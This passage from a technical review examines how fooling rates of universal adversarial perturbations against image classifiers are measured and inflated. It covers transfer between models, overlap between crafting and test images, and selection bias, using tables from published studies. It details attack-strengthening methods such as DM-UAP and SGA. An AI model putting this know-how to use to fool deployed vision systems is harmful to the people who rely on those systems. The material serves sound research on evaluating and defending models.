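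A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position. If the input is a regular wave, such as evenly spaced stripes, the output is the same wave made stronger or weaker. In a stack of such layers with nothing nonlinear in between, the direction that the network amplifies most is therefore always a single wave, and the weights determine only which one. The proof assumes that filters wrap around at the image's edges and ignores the nonlinear steps in real networks, so the result can guide a search in those networks but isn't guaranteed to hold there.

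The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Tsuzuku and Sato added one wave at a time to batches of images and recorded the fooling rate at each frequency. Convolutional networks with different designs tended to be sensitive to similar frequencies, which on ImageNet were mostly low and middle ones. The exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where most networks resisted every wave. Multilayer perceptrons, older networks without sliding filters, mostly lacked these sensitivities. The patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published from six networks also concentrate at low and middle frequencies.

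Some of what networks share seems to come from their convolutional design, not only from the photographs they were trained on. If so, cross-model fooling rates among convolutional networks could overstate how often a perturbation would fool a model with a different architecture.

Different models may also be alike in their first layer. In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021) averaged the outputs of each early layer in four ImageNet networks and compared the averages using a structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. The table shows the similarity to VGG-16.

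| Layer | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

VGG-19 stays similar to VGG-16 throughout, while the two ResNets have almost nothing in common with VGG-16 by the fourth layer. Some of the similarity at the first layer may exist only because early outputs still look like the input photograph.

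Hashemi and colleagues trained a generator to make patterns that both cause errors and strongly excite the crafting model's first layer. The pattern they crafted on ResNet-152 fools VGG-16 on 86.2% of images, compared with 70.5% for GAP, the earlier generator method they built on. This is encouraging, but it doesn't cleanly show that exciting the first layer caused the improvement. When they trained for first-layer excitement alone, the patterns fooled even their own crafting models on only 7% of images, about as many as random noise. When they removed the first-layer term, they measured only fooling rates on the crafting models, which fell from 91.3% to 84.7%, so the test doesn't show how much the term adds on other networks.

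### Directions peculiar to one set of weights

If universal patterns consisted mainly of shared directions, they should work well on a second network with the same design and training data. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, using a ten-category version of ImageNet. They crafted universal patterns and ordinary per-image perturbations on one ResNet-18, then tried both on a ResNet-18 trained from another random start and on a VGG-16. To keep the comparison fair, they used only perturbed images that had already fooled the crafting model. The universal patterns transferred much less well than the per-image perturbations to both networks, for every target category.

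These were targeted attacks, aimed at one chosen label, so ordinary fooling rates would be higher. The result therefore doesn't contradict the cross-model rates of about 50% in the 2017 matrix.

A second experiment by Park and colleagues measured how much of a perturbation's content is useful to a network that was not used to make it. They gave each training image a random label and added a perturbation aimed at that label, so the perturbations were the only systematic clue to the labels. They then trained a fresh ResNet-18 on this dataset and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images, where a network that had learned nothing would score 10%.

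| Images per perturbation | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|
| 1 (per-image) | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

The best result with fully universal patterns was 23.2%. Fitting a pattern to more images makes it more universal, but seems to leave less in it that a separately trained network can use. Sharing one budget among several images doesn't fully explain the loss, because when Park and colleagues halved the budget of the per-image perturbations, the accuracy rose slightly, to 76.6%.

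Universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than perturbations made for a single image. When magnified, a pattern aimed at "bird" contains faint bird heads, and those regions cause most of the fooling. Yet a recognisable pattern evidently does not guarantee good transfer to other models.

Park and colleagues also question whether the nearly perpendicular patterns from repeated GoogLeNet runs are a sign of diversity, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred in 2017. Universal patterns keep much of their effect when shifted sideways, and a shifted copy can be almost perpendicular to the original while having the same effect. The cosine between two patterns is thus a poor measure of how much they have in common.

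### Varying the weights during crafting

One remedy is to stop the optimiser from relying on exact weights. DM-UAP, whose results the previous section drew on, does this by changing the crafting model slightly at every step. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* states the aim as

maximise over *v* the average of *L*( *f*(*x*′ + *v*; θ′), *y* )

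Here *L* is the loss, which is high when the network gets the label *y* wrong. The weights θ′ and the image *x*′ are altered to make the loss on the unperturbed image as *low* as possible. The weights can move at most ρ from their trained values, and the image at most *r* from the real one. The pattern therefore has to fool versions of the network that are more confident in the correct label.

In practice the method works through the crafting images in batches of 125:

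1. Take ten small steps that change the weights so that the network fits the batch better.
2. Take ten small steps that change the images so that the altered network becomes surer still.
3. Add the pattern, adjust it to raise the loss on the altered network, and clip it to the budget.
4. Restore the original weights and images, and go to the next batch.

The permitted distances start small and grow over 20 passes. Changing the weights before the images worked best, and alternating between the two did worse than changing neither.

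The table compares DM-UAP with two simpler methods from the same experiment. SPGD is a plain gradient method, and AT-UAP alters the images but not the weights. All rates are averages over five networks, and the cross-model columns exclude the model used to craft the perturbation.

| Method | What varies during crafting | Self-fooling, 10,000 images | Cross-model, 10,000 images | Cross-model, 500 images |
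|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | nothing | 91.7% | 56.1% | 32.2% |
| AT-UAP | images | 94.7% | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| DM-UAP | weights and images | 95.9% | 64.3% | 59.4% |

With 10,000 crafting images, varying the images alone raises the fooling rate by 3 points on the crafting model and by less than 2 on other models. Also varying the weights adds only 1 more point on the crafting model but almost 7 on the others, as one would expect if this removes the pattern's dependence on exact weights. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of varying the weights, because DM-UAP also updates the pattern with a different optimiser. DM-UAP's gain over SPGD depends on the crafting model, from 3 points with AlexNet to 12 with GoogLeNet.

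With 500 images, AT-UAP gains 16 points on other models, so when images are scarce, much of the poor transfer comes from overfitting to them. DM-UAP adds another 11 points. On VGG-16 it takes about five times as long as SPGD, a little over two hours against 28 minutes, but the attacker has to run it only once.

Even so, the gap between self-fooling and cross-model rates narrows only a little with 10,000 images, probably because the altered networks' weights are all close to those of one trained network. Retraining from another random start can produce weights that are much further away.

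### How far apart two models can be

A "different" model can be anything from a retrained copy of the crafting model to a commercial service whose design is secret. It helps to order these cases by what the evaluation model shares with the crafting model.

| Evaluation model | Weights | Design | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crafting model | same | same | same |
| Retrained twin | different | same | same |
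| Related network | different | similar | same |
| Unrelated network | different | different | same |
| Outside system | different | often unknown | different |

Only the top row gives a self-fooling rate. Much of the evidence for the intermediate rows comes from per-image perturbations. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer less well, so those numbers are more reliable for ordering the rows than for estimating the fooling rates a universal perturbation would reach.

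Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, measured how often per-image perturbations transfer between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They crafted the perturbations on one network and tested them on 100 others with the same design, data and training procedure. An average of 8% of the attacks carried over on MNIST, and 36% on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 networks. They repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a second crafting network, which again differed only in its starting weights. Excluding perturbations that fooled no target, the two crafting networks gave the same outcome only 27% of the time.

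The low rates are partly due to the attack, which stops so close to the crafting model's decision boundary that a small shift in the boundary undoes it. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) tested per-image attacks that use up a budget of about 13 brightness levels. One such attack, crafted on a ResNet-18 and tested on another ResNet-18 trained separately on CIFAR-10, cut the target's accuracy from about 95% to 15.6%. On a DenseNet-121, the same attack cut accuracy to 15.9%, so sharing an architecture made almost no difference in that case.

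Miller and Vosoughi saved the crafting network throughout its training and attacked each saved version. Their main finding is that attacks crafted on versions from roughly the 20th to the 40th pass through the data transferred better than attacks crafted on the finished network, which took 80 to 89 passes. The best of them cut the twin's accuracy to 2.2%. They attribute this to the half-trained network's simpler decision boundaries, which have fewer local quirks to trap the attack. The advantage mostly held on ImageNet, although attacks from MobileNetV2 gained little or nothing. They did not test whether it holds for universal patterns, but their explanation fits DM-UAP's results, since both methods keep the attack from settling into details of one finished network.

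**Related networks.** Networks from the same family are not always similar. In Hashemi and colleagues' results for universal perturbations, the VGG-16 and VGG-19 patterns each fool the other network on 85% to 87% of images, but the ResNet-18 pattern fools ResNet-152 on only 50.5%. The two-network formula from the previous section gives a crafting-model bonus of 9 points for the VGG pair, 27 for the ResNet pair, and 30 to 33 for the pairs that mix the families. By this measure, the two ResNets are only slightly closer to each other than to a VGG, perhaps because one has 18 layers and the other 152.

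Recent studies of per-image perturbations also find that they transfer better between related models, though the rates vary widely. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) crafted perturbations on one ResNet and found that 82% to 91% of its errors recurred on four other ResNets, with much weaker transfer to transformers. The paper calls this "cross-model universality", although each image gets its own perturbation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) attacked networks that compare two aerial images and label what changed. The attacks succeeded 88.1% of the time on the crafting model and 4.4% on others. The highest transfer rate, 26.6%, was from one network to another with the same encoder, the part that turns an image into features. In the opposite direction, the rate was 12.8%.

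**Unrelated networks.** The largest design difference in common use is between convolutional networks and vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) reports per-image results from a collection of 36 architectures, with eight networks used for crafting and sixteen as targets. The averages below cover only networks with standard training and show the targets' accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means better transfer.

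| Crafted on ↓ / tested on → | Seven convolutional networks | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 27.3% | 52.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 41.1% | 33.9% |

Before the attack, the convolutional networks averaged 77.5% and ViT-Base scored 83.8%. The attack loses about 16 points when the perturbation is crafted on one kind of network and tested on the other, comparing the two diagonals as before. That figure comes from one transformer for crafting and one as a target, and the budget of 16 levels is larger than usual.

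The DM-UAP paper crafted universal patterns on four transformers and tested them on five convolutional networks. The average fooling rate was 33.6% for SPGD and 49.3% for DM-UAP, compared with 56.1% and 64.3% for patterns crafted on one convolutional network and tested on another. The lower rates could mean that patterns crafted on transformers are weak in general, or that they transfer poorly to convolutional networks in particular. The results don't show which, because they don't include fooling rates on the transformers themselves.

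Awad and colleagues also show that perturbations can transfer poorly between networks with nearly the same design if the networks were trained differently. They use each architecture in a standard version and an adversarially trained one, which learned from perturbed images to make it harder to fool. Perturbations crafted on a standard DenseNet-121 left a standard DenseNet-201 with 8.5% accuracy but an adversarially trained one with 46.6%. Perturbations crafted on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 brought the adversarially trained DenseNet-201 down to 6.9%. A description of the evaluation model should therefore include its training method.

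In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image-recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, whose designs and training data were secret. They tried 180 combinations of crafting network, training data and attack. One of the nine attacks was the 2017 universal algorithm, so the overall findings mostly describe per-image perturbations. Transfer was poor on average, though better than chance, and no crafting architecture was best in every case. Perturbations crafted on a medium-depth network could transfer better than those from both shallower and deeper ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between models "is not a well-defined concept". Services like these also return several labels at once, from lists that differ from ImageNet's, so researchers need new rules for deciding when a label has changed.

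Perturbations don't always transfer less well to models that differ more from the original. When Katzir and Elovici tried their MNIST perturbations on random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees, 74% transferred, compared with 8% for retrained versions of the original model, presumably because the forests were much easier to fool. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), which tested universal perturbations on large networks for analysing tissue images, reports high transfer between every pair of models, on images not used to craft the perturbations.

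### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Many deployed networks are altered copies of public ones, and these fall between the top two rows of the table. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network, usually for a new task. An attacker can download the public original and craft perturbations on it. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses this threat model and requires the perturbations to keep working after the victim fine-tunes the network. This is a plausible aim because fine-tuning may leave most of the weights near their old values, but how well the perturbations still work will depend on how many layers the owner retrains and for how long.

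Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F for five passes over images, about half of which carried one of ten universal patterns. A new pattern computed for the fine-tuned network fooled it on 76.2% of validation images, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. After a second round of fine-tuning, another new pattern fooled it on 80.0%. Both rates after fine-tuning are self-fooling rates, and they show that the defence leaves the network vulnerable to an attacker who has the new weights. They don't measure how well an old pattern fools the fine-tuned network, which is a cross-model question.

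Compression makes a network smaller, for instance by pruning (removing weights or whole filters) or quantization (storing weights with fewer digits). The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes a study in which per-image perturbations transferred between compressed and full networks, though slightly less easily at higher compression. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) found only limited transfer of universal perturbations between pruned and full networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. This difference between per-image and universal perturbations agrees with Park and colleagues' comparison, although the studies used different networks and pruning methods. A pruned copy therefore may not count as the same model in a test.

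Quantization can make self-fooling rates misleadingly low. The 2020 study found that it can mask gradients, meaning that they no longer point towards successful attacks even though such attacks exist. A pattern crafted on the quantized network then performs poorly, so the network looks robust. A useful check is to craft a pattern on the full-precision original and test it on the quantized copy. If this cross-model rate is higher than the self-fooling rate, the low self-fooling rate probably reflects a failed optimisation.

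### Changed preprocessing

Two systems with identical weights can still respond differently to a pattern, because software usually crops, resizes or compresses an image before the network receives it. The DM-UAP paper added JPEG compression before several networks and tested patterns apparently crafted on those same networks. Compression lowered the fooling rate from 97.2% to 93.0% on AlexNet and from 92.9% to 53.7% on ResNet-152. Changing only the preprocessing can therefore reduce the fooling rate about as much as switching to another network.

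Some kinds of preprocessing probably damage a universal perturbation more than others. Park and colleagues found that universal patterns survive sideways shifts, while targeted per-image perturbations fall to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. A slightly different crop should therefore do less damage to a universal pattern. Resizing could well do more, because it changes the spacing of the pattern's waves, and convolutional networks are selectively sensitive to that spacing.

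*Off the Rails* (2026) tested universal patterns on four driving planners, networks that plan a car's path from camera images. It added each pattern to the raw camera frames, which each planner then cropped, stitched and resized in its own way. Transfer was close to zero between families of planners and partial within a family. The test is realistic, since an attacker can't choose the victim's preprocessing, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in transfer comes from preprocessing, because the networks also differed. Running the same weights with each pipeline would separate the two effects.

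Preprocessing can also change the size of the perturbation without anyone noticing. Awad and colleagues found that some networks in a popular software library rescale pixel values inside the model, while others, such as MobileNet, expect values already scaled to between −1 and 1. A budget of 1 means one brightness level for networks that rescale internally and about 128 levels for those that don't. Before comparing the networks, they added the missing rescaling step so that the same budget allowed the same visible change in every network.

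## When the test images include those the perturbation was fitted to

A fooling rate can also be too high if some of the test images were used to craft the perturbation, because the test then partly repeats the crafting algorithm's own stopping check. The error depends on what share of the test images were used in crafting and how much more often the perturbation fools the model on them than on new images.

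### The overlap formula

Suppose a tester measures a pattern on *N* images, and a share *s* of them are crafting images. Let *a* be the fooling rate on these seen images and *u* the rate on the unseen rest. The pattern changes *sNa* labels among the seen images and (1 − *s*)*Nu* among the unseen ones. Dividing the total by *N* gives the reported rate:

*r* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*u* = *u* + *s*(*a* − *u*)

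If a fraction *s* of the test images were used to fit the perturbation, and it fools a fraction *a* of those images and *u* of unseen ones, the reported rate exceeds the rate on new images by *s*(*a* − *u*). For example, if the perturbation fools 90% of seen images and 80% of unseen ones, and a quarter of the test images are seen, the reported rate is 82.5%, which is 2.5 points too high.

Putting more crafting images into a test of fixed size raises *s*, but crafting on more images tends to shrink the gap between *a* and *u*, because one small perturbation can't fit the peculiarities of thousands of images. An overlap inflates the fooling rate most when the perturbation was crafted on few images and the test contains few others.

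### Thousands of crafting images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published fooling rates for both the 10,000 training images they used to craft their perturbations and the 50,000 validation images, so the two can be compared directly. All rates here are self-fooling rates in percent.

| Network | L-infinity, crafting images | L-infinity, validation images | L2, crafting images | L2, validation images |
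|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1 | 93.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| VGG-F | 93.8 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| Average | 84.9 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 86.3 |

Under either budget, the averages differ by about 0.6 points, so even a test on only crafting images (*s* = 100%) would have overstated the average by just that much. The standard error of each gap is about 0.4 points, so the gaps of 1.9 points for GoogLeNet and 2.4 for VGG-19 under the L2 budget are probably real, but several others could be due to chance.

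These gaps may slightly understate the overfitting. The networks had trained on the crafting images, and a network is usually more confident about its training images, so it should be harder to fool on them. This would offset some of the pattern's advantage on those images. Under the L2 budget, the VGG-F pattern had a fooling rate 1.1 points lower on its crafting images, a difference of nearly three standard errors, which fits this explanation.

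Hayes and Danezis avoided the problem by taking both sets from the validation images, which the networks had not trained on. They used 40 images from each category for crafting and 10 for testing, or 40,000 and 10,000 in total. As a control, they also ran the data-free method from *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017), which adjusts random noise to produce the strongest possible outputs in the network's layers. It uses no photographs, so it has no crafting images to overfit. The table gives the error rate on the 40,000 images minus the error rate on the 10,000, in percentage points.

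| Method and budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Danezis's generator, L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2017 algorithm, L-infinity | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Data-free method, L-infinity | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Hayes and Danezis's generator, L2 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2017 algorithm, L2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The control comes out at zero, give or take chance, as it should. The other gaps are small but mostly positive. (On CIFAR-10, where the seen images were the standard training set, the data-free method shows an average gap of 1.4 points. Fitting can't explain that, so gaps of this size on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence of overfitting.)

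Hayes and Danezis tested their patterns on images they had not used for crafting, but someone else might not. Anyone who tested one of these patterns on the full validation set, as is usual, would have *s* = 80%, because 40,000 of the 50,000 images were used to craft it. For the generator's VGG-19 pattern under the L2 budget, the result would be 88.3% instead of 86.0%. Averaged over the three networks, the inflation would be 1.3 points under the L2 budget and 0.3 under the L-infinity budget. Differences this small could change which of two closely matched methods ranks higher, but they would hardly change anyone's view of the attack.

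### An overlap of 64 images

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, crafted patterns from just 64 images. They chose one hidden layer of the network and searched for the pattern that changed the layer's output most, summed over the 64 images. They treated the layer as linear for small changes, so they could find the pattern by repeated matrix multiplication. The best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%.

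Khrulkov and Oseledets describe the 64 images as a random batch from "the dataset" and as less than 0.15% of it. They don't say outright which set the batch came from, but 64 images are 0.13% of the validation set and only 0.005% of the training set, so it probably came from the validation images that they also used for testing.

Including the crafting images in the test set makes no practical difference. Even if a pattern fooled its network on all 64 of them, the overlap would add 0.0013 × 40 = 0.05 percentage points to the VGG-19 result and 0.07 to the ResNet-50 result.

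### When crafting images are scarce

With few crafting images, the gap between seen and unseen images can be far larger. *Semantic Router* (2025), a paper on attacking models that take both images and text, reports an extreme case. With only ten crafting images, success was near-perfect on those images but 10% on new ones for one model, Llava, with the pattern confined to a frame. With 50 crafting images, success on new images rose to 95%. The test had only 20 images, so each one counts for five points, but a gap of about 90 points is too large to be a sampling accident. Mixing the ten crafting images in with the 20 new ones would have raised the measured success rate from 10% to about 40%.

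The gap also depends on how much freedom the pattern has. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used Perlin noise, a computer graphics texture that looks a little like a universal perturbation, and controlled it with only four settings. They tuned the settings on 50 to 500 validation images and tested the result on 5,000 others. They counted errors against the true label and used a larger budget of 16. The rates below are for Inception-v3, using the better of their two search methods.

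| Crafting images | Error rate on them | Error rate on 5,000 new images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 6.6 |
| 125 | 77.6% | 70.2% | 7.4 |
| 250 | 71.6% | 71.2% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 2.1 |

The rate on new images barely changes with the number of crafting images. Four settings leave little room for overfitting, and most of the gap is probably due to chance in the small crafting sets. A rate measured on 50 images has a standard error of about 6 points. If Co and colleagues had put the 500 crafting images into their test set of 5,000, the overlap would have added only 0.2 points.

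A pattern with a free value at every pixel can fit its crafting images much more closely. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, using images with over 1.5 million values each. One attack aimed to make the network miss all pedestrians while changing little else. At a budget of 10, it hid nearly 100% of pedestrian pixels on the crafting images, whether it was crafted on 100 images or 1,700. On new images, it hid 92% when crafted on 1,700 images and less when crafted on fewer. Metzen and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to overfitting. They reduced it by repeating one square tile across the image, which leaves fewer free values, though smaller tiles also disturbed more of the background.

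Their other attack, which made the network output the same scene for every picture, overfitted less. With 2,975 crafting images, the output matched the target scene on 92.7% of pixels for those images and 91.0% for new ones. They suggest that the larger crafting set and the constant target both helped.

Metzen and colleagues also tried the patterns on CamVid, a different collection of street scenes, without changing the network. The fixed-scene attack fell to 78% and the pedestrian attack to 84.5%. The fixed-scene attack dropped about 13 points on the new collection, compared with less than 2 on new images from the old one. New images from the same source are therefore a fairly easy test, even when none of them were used to fit the patterns.

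### What 500 images are enough for

On ImageNet, a common small-sample test uses 500 crafting images, one for every two categories. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation crafted from 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation images, compared with 78.9% for one crafted from 10,000. Later methods achieve much higher fooling rates with 500 images.

One of these is stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), from Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*. The plain gradient method, SPGD, uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so it moves each value of the pattern up or down by one fixed step, however large or small the entry is. Suppose the gradient for one value is 0.70 on one batch of images and −0.01 on the next. SPGD moves the value up a step and then back down,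 so the much larger first gradient has no net effect. SGA takes a series of trial steps on small batches, adds up their gradients and only then takes the sign. Here the sum is 0.69, so the value moves up. Liu and colleagues keep the batches small because the noise in them helps the optimiser escape from patterns that work only on particular images or models.

The table shows self-fooling rates averaged over five networks. The perturbations were crafted on ImageNet training images and tested on the validation set, so no test image was used to craft them.

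| Method | 10,000 crafting images | 500 crafting images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 79.0% | 28.7% | 50 |
| GAP | 78.9% | 65.6% | 13 |
| SPGD | 92.8% | 63.0% | 30 |
| SGA | 95.3% | 78.6% | 17 |

The drop varies widely between networks, which the averages don't show. SGA's fooling rate drops 3 points on AlexNet but 41 on ResNet-152, from 93.2% to 52.1%. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* reports an average drop of less than 4 points for DM-UAP, which varies the weights and images during crafting.

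Liu and colleagues don't report fooling rates on the crafting images, so these drops can't be read as gaps between seen and unseen images. Some of the patterns may have failed on the crafting images too. They describe 20 passes over the images in batches of 250. If they kept these settings for the small sample, SPGD took 800 steps with 10,000 images and only 40 with 500. A low rate on new images could then mean that the optimiser stopped too early. The rate on the crafting images would distinguish this from overfitting, because an unfinished pattern would do poorly on those images too.

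A small crafting set doesn't always lower the fooling rate. Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 56% on VGG-19 with 16 images, and adding more made little difference. When they ran the 2017 algorithm on 128 images, it reached only about 20%. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that the number of crafting images hardly affected two kinds of attack on ResNet-50, even with only 100. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) used a method that needs only the network's top label, crafting perturbations on 32 to 256 validation images and testing them on 10,000 others. It reports a rate above 50% with 32 images, using perturbations up to twice the usual L2 budget, and higher rates with larger sets. The number of crafting images is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap unless the method is also known.

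### Choosing the winner by its test score

Test images can inflate a fooling rate even if none of them were used to craft the perturbation. Researchers often make several perturbations, for example from different layers, random starts or stopping points, and keep the best. If they choose the one with the highest fooling rate on the test images and report that rate, it will tend to be too high, because the chosen perturbation usually did better on those images by chance than it would on new ones.

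If ten patterns all have a true fooling rate of 50%, each rate measured on *n* test images has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), which is 0.22 percentage points for 50,000 images and 5 points for 100. If the measured rates are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. That makes it about 0.3 points too high with 50,000 images and about 8 points too high with 100. The table gives the expected excess in points for other cases, all with equally good patterns and a true rate of 50%.

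| Patterns tried | 50,000 test images | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 12.5 |

The excess depends more on the number of test images than on the number of patterns. Going from ten patterns to 100 raises it by about 60%, while cutting the test set from 50,000 images to 100 multiplies it by 22.

The real excess is often smaller, because testers usually score every candidate on the same images. If the model happens to be easy to fool on those images, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect which candidate wins. As a baseline, Co and colleagues tested 10,000 patterns of random noise, which can hardly have differed in true strength, on 5,000 images. The median error rate on Inception-v3 was 27.0% and the highest was 27.9%. With independent errors, the highest should have been about 2.4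 points above the median, rather than 0.9.

The excess also shrinks when one candidate really is better. Khrulkov and Oseledets compared patterns made from four layers of VGG-19. The patterns fooled that network on 60%, 52%, 50% and 33% of the validation images, and they used the 60% pattern in their cross-model test. They chose it using the test images, but luck had almost no part in the choice because there were 50,000 images and the pattern led by 8 points.

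Reporting only the best of many patterns can also mislead readers about how well a typical pattern works, and more test images won't fix that. Co and colleagues also tried 1,000 Perlin patterns with random settings on their 5,000 test images. The median error rate was 57.7% and the best was 73.2%. Luck on the test images could explain at most about 2 points of this 15-point gap, so the best pattern really is much stronger than the median one. Their separate search supports this, because the pattern it found by tuning on other images reached 72.9% on the same test images. The 73.2% is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who can search through 1,000 patterns, but a poor guide to how well one random Perlin pattern would work. Comparing the best of ten tries with one method to a single try with another is the same mistake.

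Choosing when to stop the optimisation needs the same care. Mopuri and Garg stop their data-free optimisation when its objective levels off or when the fooling rate peaks on a small held-out set. This is sound as long as the final test excludes the held-out images.

Selecting among patterns can also bring back the effect of the crafting model. If a researcher crafts ten patterns on VGG-16 and publishes the one that fools GoogLeNet most often, the researcher has used GoogLeNet's labels to choose the pattern, so its rate on GoogLeNet is no longer a pure cross-model rate.

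### Checking a published rate

In the usual ImageNet test, with 10,000 crafting images, reusing them for the test would add about half a point to the fooling rate, while testing on the crafting model adds about 32 points. It is therefore more important to check which network the rate was measured on. Checking the images is equally important when both sets are small. If 500 crafting images made up half of a 1,000-image test, and the gap between crafting images and other images were the 17 points that SGA lost above, the overlap would add more than 8 points.

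The next thing to look up is where the crafting images came from. The words "training set" are not enough, because Hayes and Danezis and Co and colleagues use them for crafting images that they took from ImageNet's validation set. Once the reader knows the share *s*, the formula gives a lower limit for the rate on new images, even if nobody has published the rate on the seen ones. That rate can't exceed 100%, so

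*u* ≥ (*r* − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

For Khrulkov and Oseledets's VGG-19 pattern, with *r* = 60% and *s* = 0.13%, the true rate is at least 59.9%, so the overlap hardly affects the result. For a pattern that used 80% of the test images and scored 88%, the lower bound is only 40%. The true rate may well be close to 88%, but the published figure isn't enough to show that.

If the test images include those the perturbation was fitted to, its fooling rate needs to be measured again without them. Anyone who has the perturbation, the network and a list of those images can do this. If there is no list, ImageNet's 100,000 official test images are a good substitute, since researchers rarely use them to craft perturbations.

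To judge the effect of selection, the reader needs to know how many patterns the researchers tried and which images they used to choose between them. If the researchers have released all the candidates, a simple repair is to split the test images at random into two halves, choose the best pattern on one half and report its rate on the other. Swapping the halves and averaging the two rates uses every image but never tests a pattern on the images used to choose it. If the researchers have released only the chosen pattern, it can be tested on new images. A large sample is preferable, because with 100 images the standard error is up to 5 points, too much to detect most of the errors described here.

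## How the choice of test model changes which method looks best

Testing on the crafting model adds many more points to some methods' fooling rates than to others', so it can change how the methods rank. A method can come second on its crafting model and last on unrelated networks.

### Six losses, one procedure

Published methods usually differ in several ways at once, such as the crafting images, the optimiser and the running time. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, a 2023 survey by Weng, Luo and colleagues, removes most of these differences. They kept the procedure fixed and changed only the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. They compared six:

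- The feature-activation loss makes the outputs of the network's convolutional layers as strong as possible, whatever the label.
- The cosine loss makes the network's list of label scores for the perturbed image as unlike its list for the clean image as possible.
- The margin loss pushes the original label's score below that of its closest rival, up to a set margin.
- Negative cross-entropy lowers the probability of the original label.
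- Relative cross-entropy does the same, but works on the change in scores between the clean and the perturbed image.
- The least-likely-class loss pushes each image towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability.

Each pattern had an L-infinity budget of 10 and came from five passes over 20,000 ImageNet training images. Weng and colleagues tested all the patterns on the ImageNet validation set. The table shows fooling rates in percent for patterns crafted on VGG-19. The unrelated networks are DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18.

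| Loss | VGG-19 (crafting model) | VGG-16 (related) | Mean of three unrelated networks | Published average of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 96.3 | 92.5 | 54.6 | 64.1 |
| Feature activation | 95.6 | 90.8 | 30.1 | 45.3 |
| Negative cross-entropy | 94.7 | 87.5 | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 94.1 | 84.3 | 39.5 | 50.7 |
| Least-likely class | 89.4 | 79.4 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
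| Margin | 88.7 | 75.3 | 33.0 | 43.6 |

The feature-activation loss ranks second on VGG-19 but last on each of the three unrelated networks. The least-likely-class loss moves from fifth to second. Six of the 15 pairs of losses change order. The drop in fooling rate from the crafting model to the unrelated networks ranges from 42 points for the cosine loss to 65 for the feature-activation loss, so no single correction would fix the ranking.

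The gap between the best and worst losses also grows, from less than 8 points on VGG-19 to about 24 on the unrelated networks. Someone who saw only the first column might reasonably conclude that the choice of loss hardly matters.

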